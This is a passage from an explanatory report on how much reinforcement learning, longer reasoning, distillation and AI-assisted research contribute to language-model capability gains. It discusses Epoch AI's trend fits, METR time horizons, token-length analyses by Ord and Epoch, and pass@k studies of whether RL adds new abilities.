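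One is mid-training. Cursor built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on the same open model, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and attributes the later model's improvement to more training, more complex RL environments and new learning methods. But before any RL, Cursor had put Composer 2 through another round of pretraining to improve its knowledge and coding ability, so the difference between Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5 includes the effect of that round as well as the RL. Matched losses don't necessarily solve the problem. If a developer measures the loss before mid-training, two models can have the same loss and still enter RL with very different preparation.

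Distillation also complicates the comparison. When the base is fixed, gains from distillation will look like a success for post-training whether or not the new model had much RL of its own. Outsiders often can't tell whether a model was distilled. The reader who commented on the Mythos pair had assumed that Anthropic's smaller Haiku and Sonnet models were distilled from larger ones, but began to doubt it because Kaplan placed Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 in one chart, as if they had gone through comparable RL. The chart is weak evidence, and the question matters because if the small models learned from a large one, their gains are little help in estimating how much a given amount of RL improves a given base.

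The name of a training stage doesn't reliably indicate what kind of training happens in it. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's warning that, under a cap on pretraining loss, companies could move ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage. Such a model would have a high pretraining loss and an impressive improvement "from RL", although part of the improvement would come from imitation.

For these reasons, a gain on a fixed base measures everything the developer changed after pretraining. It is an upper limit on what the additional RL contributed only if none of the other changes lowered the score. Training a model to be safer, briefer or more pleasant to use can lower its benchmark scores, in which case the additional RL contributed more than the total gain. The comparison also leaves out any RL the older model already had, so the Composer pair can show the effect of the additional RL, but not the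 effect of all the RL used to train Composer 1.5.

Another difficulty is that developers usually don't release a model if its RL run achieved nothing, so a list of famous pairs will exaggerate the typical gain. A wider selection from Epoch AI's table helps a little. Each row below compares a model that answers directly with a reasoning model that apparently has the same or nearly the same base, with gains rounded to whole points.

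| Answers directly | Reasons at length | ECI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | o1 | 128.8 to 142.7 | 14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 134.3 to 141.8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 133.1 to 139.7 | 7 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct (July 2025) | Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025) | 139.0 to 144.8 | 6 |
| Kimi K2 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 140.6 to 146.1 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024) | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 135.2 to 136.2 | 1 |

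OpenAI's pair, the one cited most often in arguments, shows by far the largest gain. A gain of 6 or 7 points is more typical, and the gain from Google's early attempt is smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Some of the variation in gains comes from the models in the first column. By mid-2025, developers were also using RL on models that answer directly, so RL could have raised both Qwen scores, and the gap between them reflects the difference between two kinds of post-training.

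Scores kept rising after developers switched to reasoning. R1's May update gained 2.3 points in just over four months, or about 6 points a year. That is close to Ivanov's estimate of 6.9 points a year for open-weight reasoning models at a fixed pretraining loss. OpenAI improved about twice as fast from o1 to o3, but used roughly ten times the RL compute and ten times the thinking. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading companies' closed models. It also leaves out the gain from the first switch to reasoning, because every model in the sample was already a reasoning model. For OpenAI, that switch brought about three quarters of the gain from GPT-4o to o3.

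## Did progress speed up when RL arrived?

If RL on verifiable tasks was a large new source of progress, the best scores across all leading models should have begun to rise faster around the time companies adopted it. They did, but researchers disagree about when the change came, how general it was and what else was changing in the same months.

### A bend in the capability index

Epoch AI analysed 149 models released from December 2021 to December 2025. Only 17 of them set a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index when they came out. The record rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year after that.

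To find the break, Epoch AI fitted a line with one bend in it to the 17 records:

$$\text{ECI}(t) = a + b\,t + c\,\max(0,\ t-\tau)$$

Here t is the release date and τ is the date of the bend. Before τ the last term is zero and the slope is b, and afterwards the slope is b + c. For a given τ, least squares finds the a, b and c that minimize the sum of the squared errors. Epoch AI did this for 5,000 possible dates and kept the one with the smallest error, April 8, 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, so c is about 7.1.

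A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because c can be zero, so a fair comparison has to penalise it for its two extra parameters, c and τ. Epoch AI did this with two standard criteria, AIC and BIC. The data supported the bent line about 13.5 times as strongly as the straight one by AIC, and 5.7 times by BIC, which has the heavier penalty here. Epoch AI also randomly resampled the data 2,000 times, and the bent line scored better on AIC in 90% of the samples and on BIC in about 80%. This is decent evidence that progress sped up, but 17 points are too few to estimate the size of the change precisely. The 90% interval for the ratio of the two slopes runs from 1.3 to 3.1.

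### Did it come too early?

The 90% interval for the date of the bend runs from March 17, 2023 to August 19, 2024. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on September 12, 2024, more than three weeks after that interval ends and five months after the best-fitting date. Taken at face value, these dates mean that progress sped up before anyone outside OpenAI could use a model trained in the new way.

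The objection is weaker than it looks, because Epoch AI's formula lets the trend line change slope but not jump. If scores jump on one day and then climb more steeply, a continuous line can reach the higher level only by starting its steeper climb before that day.

A later analysis by Epoch AI, using data from September 1, 2026, gives a rough idea of how early. Epoch AI fitted one line to record-setting reasoning models, which gained 14 points a year, and another to other record-setting models, which gained 6. On the day o1-preview was released, the reasoning line is at 137.3 and the other at 132.6, a jump of almost 5 points. Extended backwards, the lines cross in early February 2024. A continuous line fitted to all the records could therefore bend in the spring even if nothing unusual happened until September.

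The fit is also not very sensitive to the date. With the bend fixed at September 12, 2024, the line explains 96.0% of the variation in the 17 scores, compared with 96.5% for the best date and 94.1% for a straight line. One of the 17 points seems to have the wrong date. The older dataset lists Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with a score of 132.3 and a release date in May 2024, but the newer one lists two versions, a May version that scored 127.2 and a September version that scored 132.7. Correcting this moves the best date only to May, so the error isn't the main reason for the early bend.

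Some of the early improvement was probably real. In Epoch AI's copy of METR's data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, has a time horizon of 19 minutes, and no earlier model reached 9 minutes. The October update of Claude reached 30 minutes and o1-preview only 22, even though the Claude models answered without a long chain of thought. The margins of error are wide, but like Claude's ECI scores, these figures suggest that something besides long chains of thought was already improving models by mid-2024.

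The way Epoch AI sorts models also weakens the comparison of 14 points with 6. It counts every model up to GPT-4.5, in February 2025, as non-reasoning unless it is on a list of seven exceptions, and counts every later model as reasoning. Because the slower line ends in early 2025, we can't tell from it whether models that answer directly began improving faster after that. Moonshot's Kimi K2, which answers directly, scored 140.6 that July, almost 3 points above the slower line if it were extended to that date. That could be the start of a speed-up, but the gap is within the uncertainty of the score.

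### Measures other than the index

In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for each measure and checked how well each curve predicted the following six months. This is stricter than fitting the whole history at once, because a curve that follows noise in the early data will predict badly.

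On the first three measures, fitting one line to reasoning models and another to the rest gave the best predictions. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast. But on any one measure, some smoothly accelerating curves predicted about as well. These data therefore don't rule out a gradual acceleration, which would be harder to attribute to a single new method.

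WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. This is surprising if RL speeds up progress on checkable tasks in general, since a program can score WeirdML too. Epoch AI suggests this may be because WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that companies had not focused on in RL training. If so, the speed-up depended on which tasks companies chose for RL training. However, the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the test could easily have missed an acceleration.

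The three measures that did accelerate are weighted towards tasks that a program can check. Progress on other tasks may have been slower. As one sign of this, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff did not find any AI-designed evaluation useful.

The most dramatic numbers come from METR's time horizon, which doubled about every seven months over METR's original period. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The horizon used to be multiplied by about 3.3 each year, and is now multiplied by about 10. When Epoch AI ran its bent-line fit on the time horizons available in late 2025, it found a 40% speed-up in October 2024, much closer to the arrival of o1 than the April date for the ECI.

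METR can only estimate how long the tasks behind these horizons take humans. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in those estimates through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though a systematic error in the human times could more than double or halve the horizons themselves. The doubling time is less sensitive because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the growth rate unchanged. METR's more skilled testers may have tended to do the harder tasks, which has not been tested. That would make those tasks look too short and the doubling time wrong too.

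### Large increases in RL without large jumps

In August 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, compared this record with arguments that greatly scaling up RL would bring very fast progress in 2025, perhaps an eight-hour time horizon by that summer. Greenblatt had taken those arguments seriously. GPT-5, the leading model that August, reached a little over two hours.

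In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt put the doubling time at around 135 days in 2025, compared with about 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. Progress was perhaps 50% faster than before, but large increases in RL had not produced very large jumps. Greenblatt also thought the data were consistent with a one-time bump when o3 came out, followed by a pace closer to the historical average.

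If a new method adds a fixed amount to scores, they jump once and then rise at the old rate again. They keep rising faster than before only if some input keeps growing, such as RL compute, the length of answers or the number of good training tasks.

Later results are evidence against a one-time bump. From o3 in April 2025 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the ECI record rose from 147.1 to 162.5, about 13 points a year and well above the rate before 2024. Greenblatt expected time horizons to double about every 170 days over the following two years, and the November 2026 figure works out to about 110 days. But the original objection still applies, because the 4-point gain from o1 to o3 took roughly ten times the RL compute and ten times the reasoning. Whatever RL contributed in 2025 came steadily and required very large increases in training.

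### What the dates can rule out

Timing is most useful for ruling out causes that came too late. The pretraining loss that Cotra and Denain analysed began to fall quickly only in early 2026, so that change can't have caused a speed-up in 2024. AI coding agents were also too weak in 2024 to have made AI research much faster.

Timing is much less useful for separating causes that arrived together. Epoch AI notes that heavier use of RL, more inference compute and written-out reasoning all arrived within the same few months, and an industry-wide trend can't show how much each contributed. Such a trend also combines companies that may have adopted the same method at different times. The case for RL would be considerably stronger if each company's progress sped up when that company adopted large-scale RL, and not when its competitors adopted it.

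### OpenAI and Anthropic sped up at different times

The pseudonymous AI blogger nostalgebraist made an argument of this kind in November 2026, on a running thread called *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). According to nostalgebraist, the 2024 acceleration was an acceleration at OpenAI, whose models set most of the industry's records at the time. Progress at Anthropic did not speed up in 2024. Its pace roughly doubled in late 2025, much as OpenAI's had a year earlier. On this account, each company's pace doubled once, and the industry's record has not sped up twice.

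Epoch AI's September 2026 table allows a rough check. The last column divides the gain between two models by the time between their releases.

| Company | From | To | ECI | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 126.2 to 129.1 | 2 |
| OpenAI | o1 (December 2024) | GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 142.7 to 161.7 | 14 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 (July 2023) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 119.5 to 146.9 | 12 |
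| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 146.9 to 162.5 | 22 |

The table supports the general pattern. Anthropic's pace hardly changed in 2024, rising from about 11 points a year before Claude 3.5 Sonnet to about 13 from then until September 2025. Anthropic was already close to the pace that OpenAI reached only with reasoning models.

The size of each change is much less certain. OpenAI's first figure depends on which version of GPT-4 is the starting point. The June 2023 version scored only 121.9, and starting there gives 6 points a year instead of 2, so OpenAI's pace roughly doubles. Anthropic's second figure depends heavily on Fable 5. If the period ends with Claude Opus 4.8, released 12 days earlier, the pace is 16 points a year, only a third faster than before.

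Based on this pattern, nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic sped up in late 2025 because it began large-scale RL on reasoning later than OpenAI did. The scale matters because Anthropic had released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so adopting reasoning can't by itself explain a change more than half a year later. The explanation requires a sharp increase in RL during 2025, but Anthropic hasn't published its RL compute by date, so nostalgebraist is inferring when the increase happened from the speed-up it is supposed to explain.

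### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR attributes more of the recent speed-up to the help that Anthropic's researchers get from the company's own models. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

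The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included every developer's models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests this difference may arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

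Including recent unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the public models alone could be read as a single step up at Mythos, with no other change in pace. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend. Fable 5, which greatly raises Anthropic's pace in the table above, is a version of Mythos 5.

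METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. But METR also thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025, when the change began (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). So nostalgebraist's explanation of how the speed-up started could still be right, even if AI assistance sustains it now.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. This counts against the simplest RL explanation, that Anthropic just trained with more compute, but it doesn't obviously rule out that Anthropic moved compute from pretraining to RL while the total grew at its usual rate.

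AI assistance would need to be very powerful to have this effect. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and the efficiency of the methods. If compute grows at its old rate, efficiency has to improve about 2 to 3 times as fast to double the pace of overall progress. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of the work done, so researchers have to do 4 to 9 times as much work. Cotra raises the figure to perhaps 10 because the easier improvements run out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is consistent with that estimate, though people can easily misjudge how much a tool helps them.

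The RL and AI-assistance explanations are also partly about different questions. METR estimates how much of the speed-up comes from AI doing research work, but not which stage of training that research improved. If Claude helped Anthropic's staff build better RL tasks, AI assistance would have sped up progress by improving RL. RL had also helped make Claude good enough at programming to assist.

To separate these effects, outsiders would need to know how Anthropic's RL compute, pretraining and research methods changed month by month. METR had access to data on pretraining, RL and the training compute for each, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Cotra says the redactions include METR's reasons for giving AI assistance most of the credit.

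## How much of the gain comes from longer thinking?

When thinking at length, Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, writes roughly 20 to 60 times as many tokens per question as the model it replaced, based on token counts in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. To separate the effect of RL's changes to the model from the effect of the extra tokens, researchers have to compare the models at the same number of tokens per question.

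### Why RL makes answers longer

Some of the extra length is useful, because a model that checks its result or tries another method gets more answers right. But some of it can come from how GRPO calculates its updates. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) points out that GRPO spreads an answer's advantage evenly over its tokens. In a group of eight answers with two right, each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. Each token's share is −0.00058 if the wrong answer is 1,000 tokens long, and a tenth of that if it is 10,000 tokens long. GRPO therefore penalizes each token less in long wrong answers than in short ones, and wrong answers grow longer during training. People can easily mistake this growth for a model learning to reason.

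The choice of algorithm can even reverse the trend toward longer answers. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) compares two training runs that started from the same model and differed only in the update formula. GRPO made the answers longer, while a related algorithm called GSPO made them shorter. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes a training method that discourages unnecessary length. In many settings, models trained this way score higher than those trained with standard GRPO and give shorter answers. So a model can improve without giving longer answers, and longer answers don't show that it reasons better.

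### Comparing models at different lengths

OpenAI's early results for o3 show that comparing models can be misleading when answer length varies. On ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that are easy for people, the best score rose from 32% with o1 to 88% with o3 within months. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Toby Ord notes that OpenAI never tested the two models at the same cost per task. The cheapest version of o3 used more than 10 times as much inference compute as the cheapest version of o1, and the version that scored 88% used more than 1,000 times as much. That version cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person would solve one for about $3. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for this benchmark. Ord thought o3 was probably better at a given cost, but the published figures were only weak evidence of this.

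A fair comparison needs scores for one model at several answer lengths. Epoch AI had tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking and with several thinking budgets, and in October 2025 Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, used those results to split the gain in two. Ord plotted the model's score on each benchmark against the number of tokens it wrote, with the tokens on a logarithmic scale. The points lay close to a straight line, which means that each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of points:

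$$S(T) = a + b\log_{10} T$$

Here S is the score, T is the number of tokens, and a and b describe the line. Ord then placed the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the chart, on the assumption that Anthropic had trained 3.7 from it. If the older model wrote T₀ tokens and scored S₀, and the newer one wrote T₁ tokens at its longest, the total gain is

$$S(T_1) - S_0 = \big[S(T_0) - S_0\big] + b\log_{10}\frac{T_1}{T_0}$$

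The part in brackets is the gain at equal answer length, which Ord calls the RL boost. It is the distance from the older model's score up to the newer model's line. The rest of the gain comes from longer answers and is the rise along that line.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from extra length | Share from extra length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
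| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice papers for the AIME) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the extra 28 points required answers about 30 times as long, which works out to 19 points for each tenfold increase in length. At that rate, the 6-point RL boost roughly equals the gain from doubling the length of the answers.

The split for the mock AIME is probably too extreme. The older model scored close to zero there, and a straight line would eventually predict scores below zero, which are impossible. An S-shaped curve would flatten out near the bottom and put the newer model further above the older one at equal length. Ord tried such curves and found that the gain at equal length was still much smaller than the gain from extra length. The split matters for cost because a company pays for training once but pays for 30 times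 as many tokens every time someone uses the model at that level.

### Why Epoch AI's estimate was about half

Ord was responding to an earlier estimate by Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, who had used the same models and attributed the gain about equally to training and longer thinking. They expressed the gain as a multiple of pretraining compute, called the compute-equivalent gain. To calculate it, they fitted an S-shaped curve relating pretraining compute to performance, using the scores of several models in one family. They used the curve to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to match the reasoning model, then divided that by the compute the ordinary model had actually used. For o1 over GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, the result was about 9, meaning that reasoning helped as much as using nine times the pretraining compute would have.

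For Claude, the total gain was around tenfold, with estimates ranging from 1 to 100 times. Ho and Berg could split this gain because Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with extended thinking switched off. They attributed the improvement from Claude 3.5 to the non-thinking 3.7 to training, and the further improvement with thinking switched on to inference compute. These gains multiply, so an even split of a tenfold gain would be about 3.2 times from each.

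Even with extended thinking switched off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet still wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a weakness in the comparison that Ho and Berg noted themselves. They attributed the benefit of those extra tokens to training, while Ord attributed it to longer thinking.

That difference explains most of the disagreement, at least on MATH. By Ord's trend, using two to three times as many tokens adds 6 to 9 points. Counting those points as training gains raises RL's contribution from 6 points to between 12 and 15, or 34% to 44% of the total. The same calculation gives about a third for the mock AIME and a little over half for GPQA Diamond. The rest of the disagreement could come from the units, since a percentage point can correspond to very different amounts of pretraining compute at different places on the S-shaped curve.

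### How good is the comparison?

Ord's result depends on a guess about Claude's base model. The guess has some support, since Anthropic described Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking as an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But even though the two models' pretraining losses match, Anthropic may not have trained 3.7 Sonnet from the finished October version of 3.5 Sonnet.

Ord argues that if his guess is wrong and Anthropic started from something better than the October model, RL's part of the 6-point gain on MATH would be even smaller, because some of the gain would come from the better starting point. Any new fine-tuning data would also reduce RL's part. But Anthropic may already have used RL on the October model, and Ord's method would then underestimate RL's contribution because it leaves out that earlier RL.

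The result also comes from one pair of models and three benchmarks, all in mathematics or science. The split may differ for a later model with far more RL. Ord wanted to see the same analysis for other companies and later generations, but outsiders mostly lack the data. If they used this method on public models, the measured RL boost would include the effects of every other change between releases.

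### Could the older model have used the extra tokens?

Suppose the guess about the base is right and every number is exact. It still doesn't follow that 82% of the gain on MATH would have happened without RL. That would require the older model to benefit from 30 times as many tokens, which nobody tested. Measured in points above the older model's score, the results on MATH look like this:

| | Short answers | Long answers |
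|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 0 | not tested |
| After RL | 6 | 34 |

If the older model would have gained nothing from thinking longer, RL adds 6 points for short answers and 34 for long ones. The Shapley rule averages the two, which gives RL 20 of the 34 points, or 59%. If the older model would have gained the full 28 points, RL adds 6 points at either length, or 18% of the total. Without a test of the older model with longer thinking, we can't tell whether longer thinking was a separate cause of the gain or the main way RL helped.

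Ord accepts that RL made the longer reasoning productive. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) makes the stronger claim that scaling RL lets models do tasks they could not do before with any amount of inference compute, including many of the long tasks in METR's tests. If so, the empty cell in the table would be close to zero for those tasks.

Using more compute to answer a question probably helps in some cases even without RL. Some sampling methods draw better answers from a base model. Another approach is brute force, which means running a model hundreds or thousands of times and keeping the best solution. Forethought reproduces results in which this raised scores from about 20% to 80%, roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the compute, much as o1's scores rose. But brute force needs some way to recognise the best solution, such as a set of tests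 for a program. A long chain of thought works even on questions where no such check is available when the model answers.

### When RL makes answers shorter

The gain at equal length also depends on which length a researcher chooses. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, trained three small models with GRPO under a strict limit on the length of each attempt. An attempt that reached the limit without an answer earned no reward. They then tested the models with both smaller and much larger limits. In one run, they trained Qwen3.5-4B with a limit of 8,000 tokens, and its accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME was as follows:

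| Token limit in the test | Before this RL | After this RL |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.3% | 22.7% |
| 8,000 | 9.2% | 50.4% |
| 16,000 | 34.2% | 56.5% |
| 32,000 | 65.4% | 56.5% |
| 64,000 | 78.8% | 56.5% |

Testing only at 8,000 tokens would show that RL raised the model's score by 41 points, but at 64,000 tokens the same RL lowered the score by 22. With a training limit of 4,000 tokens, the effect of RL ranged from a gain of 34.8 points when tested at 4,000 tokens to a loss of 30.2 at 64,000. All 18 of the main training runs on mathematics showed a similar reversal from gain to loss.

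The starting model here already reasoned at length, unlike the one in Ord's comparison. It wrote about 27,000 tokens on average when allowed 64,000, and when allowed only 8,000, it hit the limit before finishing in 95% of its attempts. RL trained it to finish within the limit. To see how much of the improvement came from finishing alone, Zavidnyi and colleagues cut off the untrained model's reasoning at 4,000 tokens and made it answer. Accuracy rose by 56 points on GPQA Diamond but by only 9 on the AIME, so RL's improvement on the AIME came mostly from making the reasoning itself more compact.

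The researchers also tried to make a trained model think for longer by removing its final answer and adding the word "Wait". With a limit of 64,000 tokens, the model gained nothing on the AIME and at most 5 points on the other two tests. This fits the view that extra tokens help only a model that has learned to use them. The test is weak, though, because the model wrote at most about 2,700 more tokens, and its training had favoured short answers.

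These models have only a few billion parameters, and large companies may allow much longer answers during training. Still, the results show that RL doesn't always work by making answers longer. It can also fit more of the reasoning into fewer tokens, and testing at only one length can make this change look like a large gain or a large loss.

### Later models need fewer tokens

OpenAI's reasoning models kept improving at a fixed length of thinking. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord reads from OpenAI's charts that o3 needed about a third as many tokens as o1 to reach the same score. GPT-5 needed about a third as many as o3 on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. Ord's estimate that 10,000 times more RL compute improves performance about as much as 100 times more thinking is based partly on these comparisons. On a test where ten times as many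 tokens add 30 points, as Ord finds for the AIME, a model that needs a third of the tokens would score about 14 points higher at the same length.

Epoch AI gives a more dramatic example from FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems. In April 2025, o4-mini at its high reasoning setting used about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% accuracy. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 at its low setting reached the same accuracy with about 5 million. The cost fell only about threefold, because each GPT-5.2 token cost more. Across tasks, Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. That makes the high cost of longer thinking look more temporary than Ord suggested.

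The FrontierMath figures don't show how much of the drop in token use came from RL. The higher price per token could mean that GPT-5.2 is a larger model that does more with each token, and OpenAI may also have changed its pretraining or fine-tuning data. Companies can also train directly for brevity, and Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning much less wordy than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. But if a new model matches an earlier model's score with an eighth of the tokens, longer thinking can't explain the improvement.

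### METR's hypothesis

How well a model uses extra tokens may also help explain a puzzle in OpenAI's figures. Cotra and Denain found that the company's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since early 2026, but neither the ECI nor METR's capability index shows a matching acceleration. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises a research note of December 5, 2026, in which Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed an explanation. They suggest that models differ in how effectively they use additional output tokens, and that progress on this can raise benchmark scores while the pretraining loss hardly moves. The balance between lower pretraining loss and better use of output tokens has varied among OpenAI's models, and both indexes let models write long answers.

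On this account, better use of tokens could have raised scores in 2024 and 2025 while the loss was nearly flat. The loss fell faster in 2026, which could have kept scores rising at a similar pace if the use of tokens was improving more slowly. That fits GPT-4o and o1, which have the same loss but very different scores. But METR offers the idea only as a possible explanation, in a format that it reviews less thoroughly than its reports. Nobody has measured the use of tokens separately, and an unmeasured factor can account for almost any mismatch between loss and scores. Even if the hypothesis is right, RL may not be the only source of the skill, since a model can also learn to use long reasoning by imitating worked solutions.

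OpenAI could test the idea by running its old and new models under the same small token limit. If METR's researchers are right, scores under that limit should have changed little from GPT-4o to o3 and risen much faster in 2026.

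## Does RL teach new abilities or bring out existing ones?

Researchers have tested whether RL gives a model abilities that its base model lacks by having both models try the same problems many times. If the base model solves a problem once in 256 attempts, the ability was arguably there already and RL only made it reliable. If the base model fails every time and the RL-trained model succeeds, RL seems to have added an ability.

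### Counting one success in many attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Testers could make exactly k attempts and see whether any succeeds, but the result would depend heavily on luck. They therefore make a larger number of attempts, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all wrong. With 2 correct answers in 10 attempts, for example, 56 of the 120 ways to pick three attempts include no correct answer, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. This estimator is unbiased, meaning it is right on average. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^k gives 49% here and is too low on average.

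Researchers usually read pass@1 as a measure of reliability, and pass@k at a large k as a measure of how many problems a model can solve at all. RL can move the two in opposite directions. Take an invented test with two problems:

| | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A, one attempt | 10% | 95% |
| Problem B, one attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 6% | 47.5% |
| Average pass@256 | 99.7% | 50% |

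With 256 attempts, the base model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model never solves B. The trained model is ahead for up to 13 attempts, after which the base model leads. Anyone who uses the model once per question would much prefer the trained version, but after RL the model can no longer solve B, which it used to solve occasionally.

### Base models catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. It compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with versions that other researchers had trained by RL. The main comparison used six math tests, with up to 128 or 1,024 attempts per problem depending on the test. The paper also compared models on programming and on math problems with images.

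The RL-trained models solved more problems when given a single attempt, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. For one 7-billion-parameter pair, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once, including all 19 that the RL-trained model solved. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved all but one of the 20 that the RL-trained model solved.

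Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others as training went on:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss in pass@256 came afterwards. On the training problems, pass@1 kept rising, from 26% at step 150 to 43% at step 450. The later loss may therefore be partly due to overfitting on a small set of problems, and more varied training might prevent some of it.

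Distillation had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek made by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on R1's answers clearly outperformed its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that a stronger teacher can pass on new ways of reasoning, while RL is limited by what the base model can already do. But some of what the smaller model learned from R1 may have come from the RL that DeepSeek used to train R1.

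### Longer training on more kinds of task

Researchers at Nvidia objected that experiments like these had trained models too briefly and on too few subjects. In their 2025 project ProRL (prolonged RL), they trained a small model for much longer and reported gains even on tasks where the base model had failed on every attempt.

*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), a companion report, describes the training. The researchers started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. They trained it on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions, which took about 16,000 GPU-hours, or three weeks on 32 chips. Long RL runs often stall because the model's answers become too alike, leaving little difference between good and bad attempts to learn from. To prevent this, the researchers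 sampled with more randomness, kept GRPO's penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model, and periodically replaced that copy with a newer one.

Accuracy on a single attempt rose by 15 points in mathematics, 14 in programming and 55 on logic puzzles. The puzzle gain came partly from better formatting, since the starting model often failed even simple arithmetic by putting its answers in the wrong tag. The trained model still made little progress on some harder puzzles and games. Liu and colleagues suggest that it lacked skills or background knowledge that further fine-tuning might have to supply.

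A later retest, with several of the ProRL researchers among its authors, was less favourable to the claim that RL had expanded the model's abilities. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, gave ProRL's starting model and its trained models between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question. For the second version of the trained model, the results on 3,404 questions were:

| Solved at least once by | Questions |
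|---|---|
| Both models | 2,388 |
| Only the RL-trained model | 48 |
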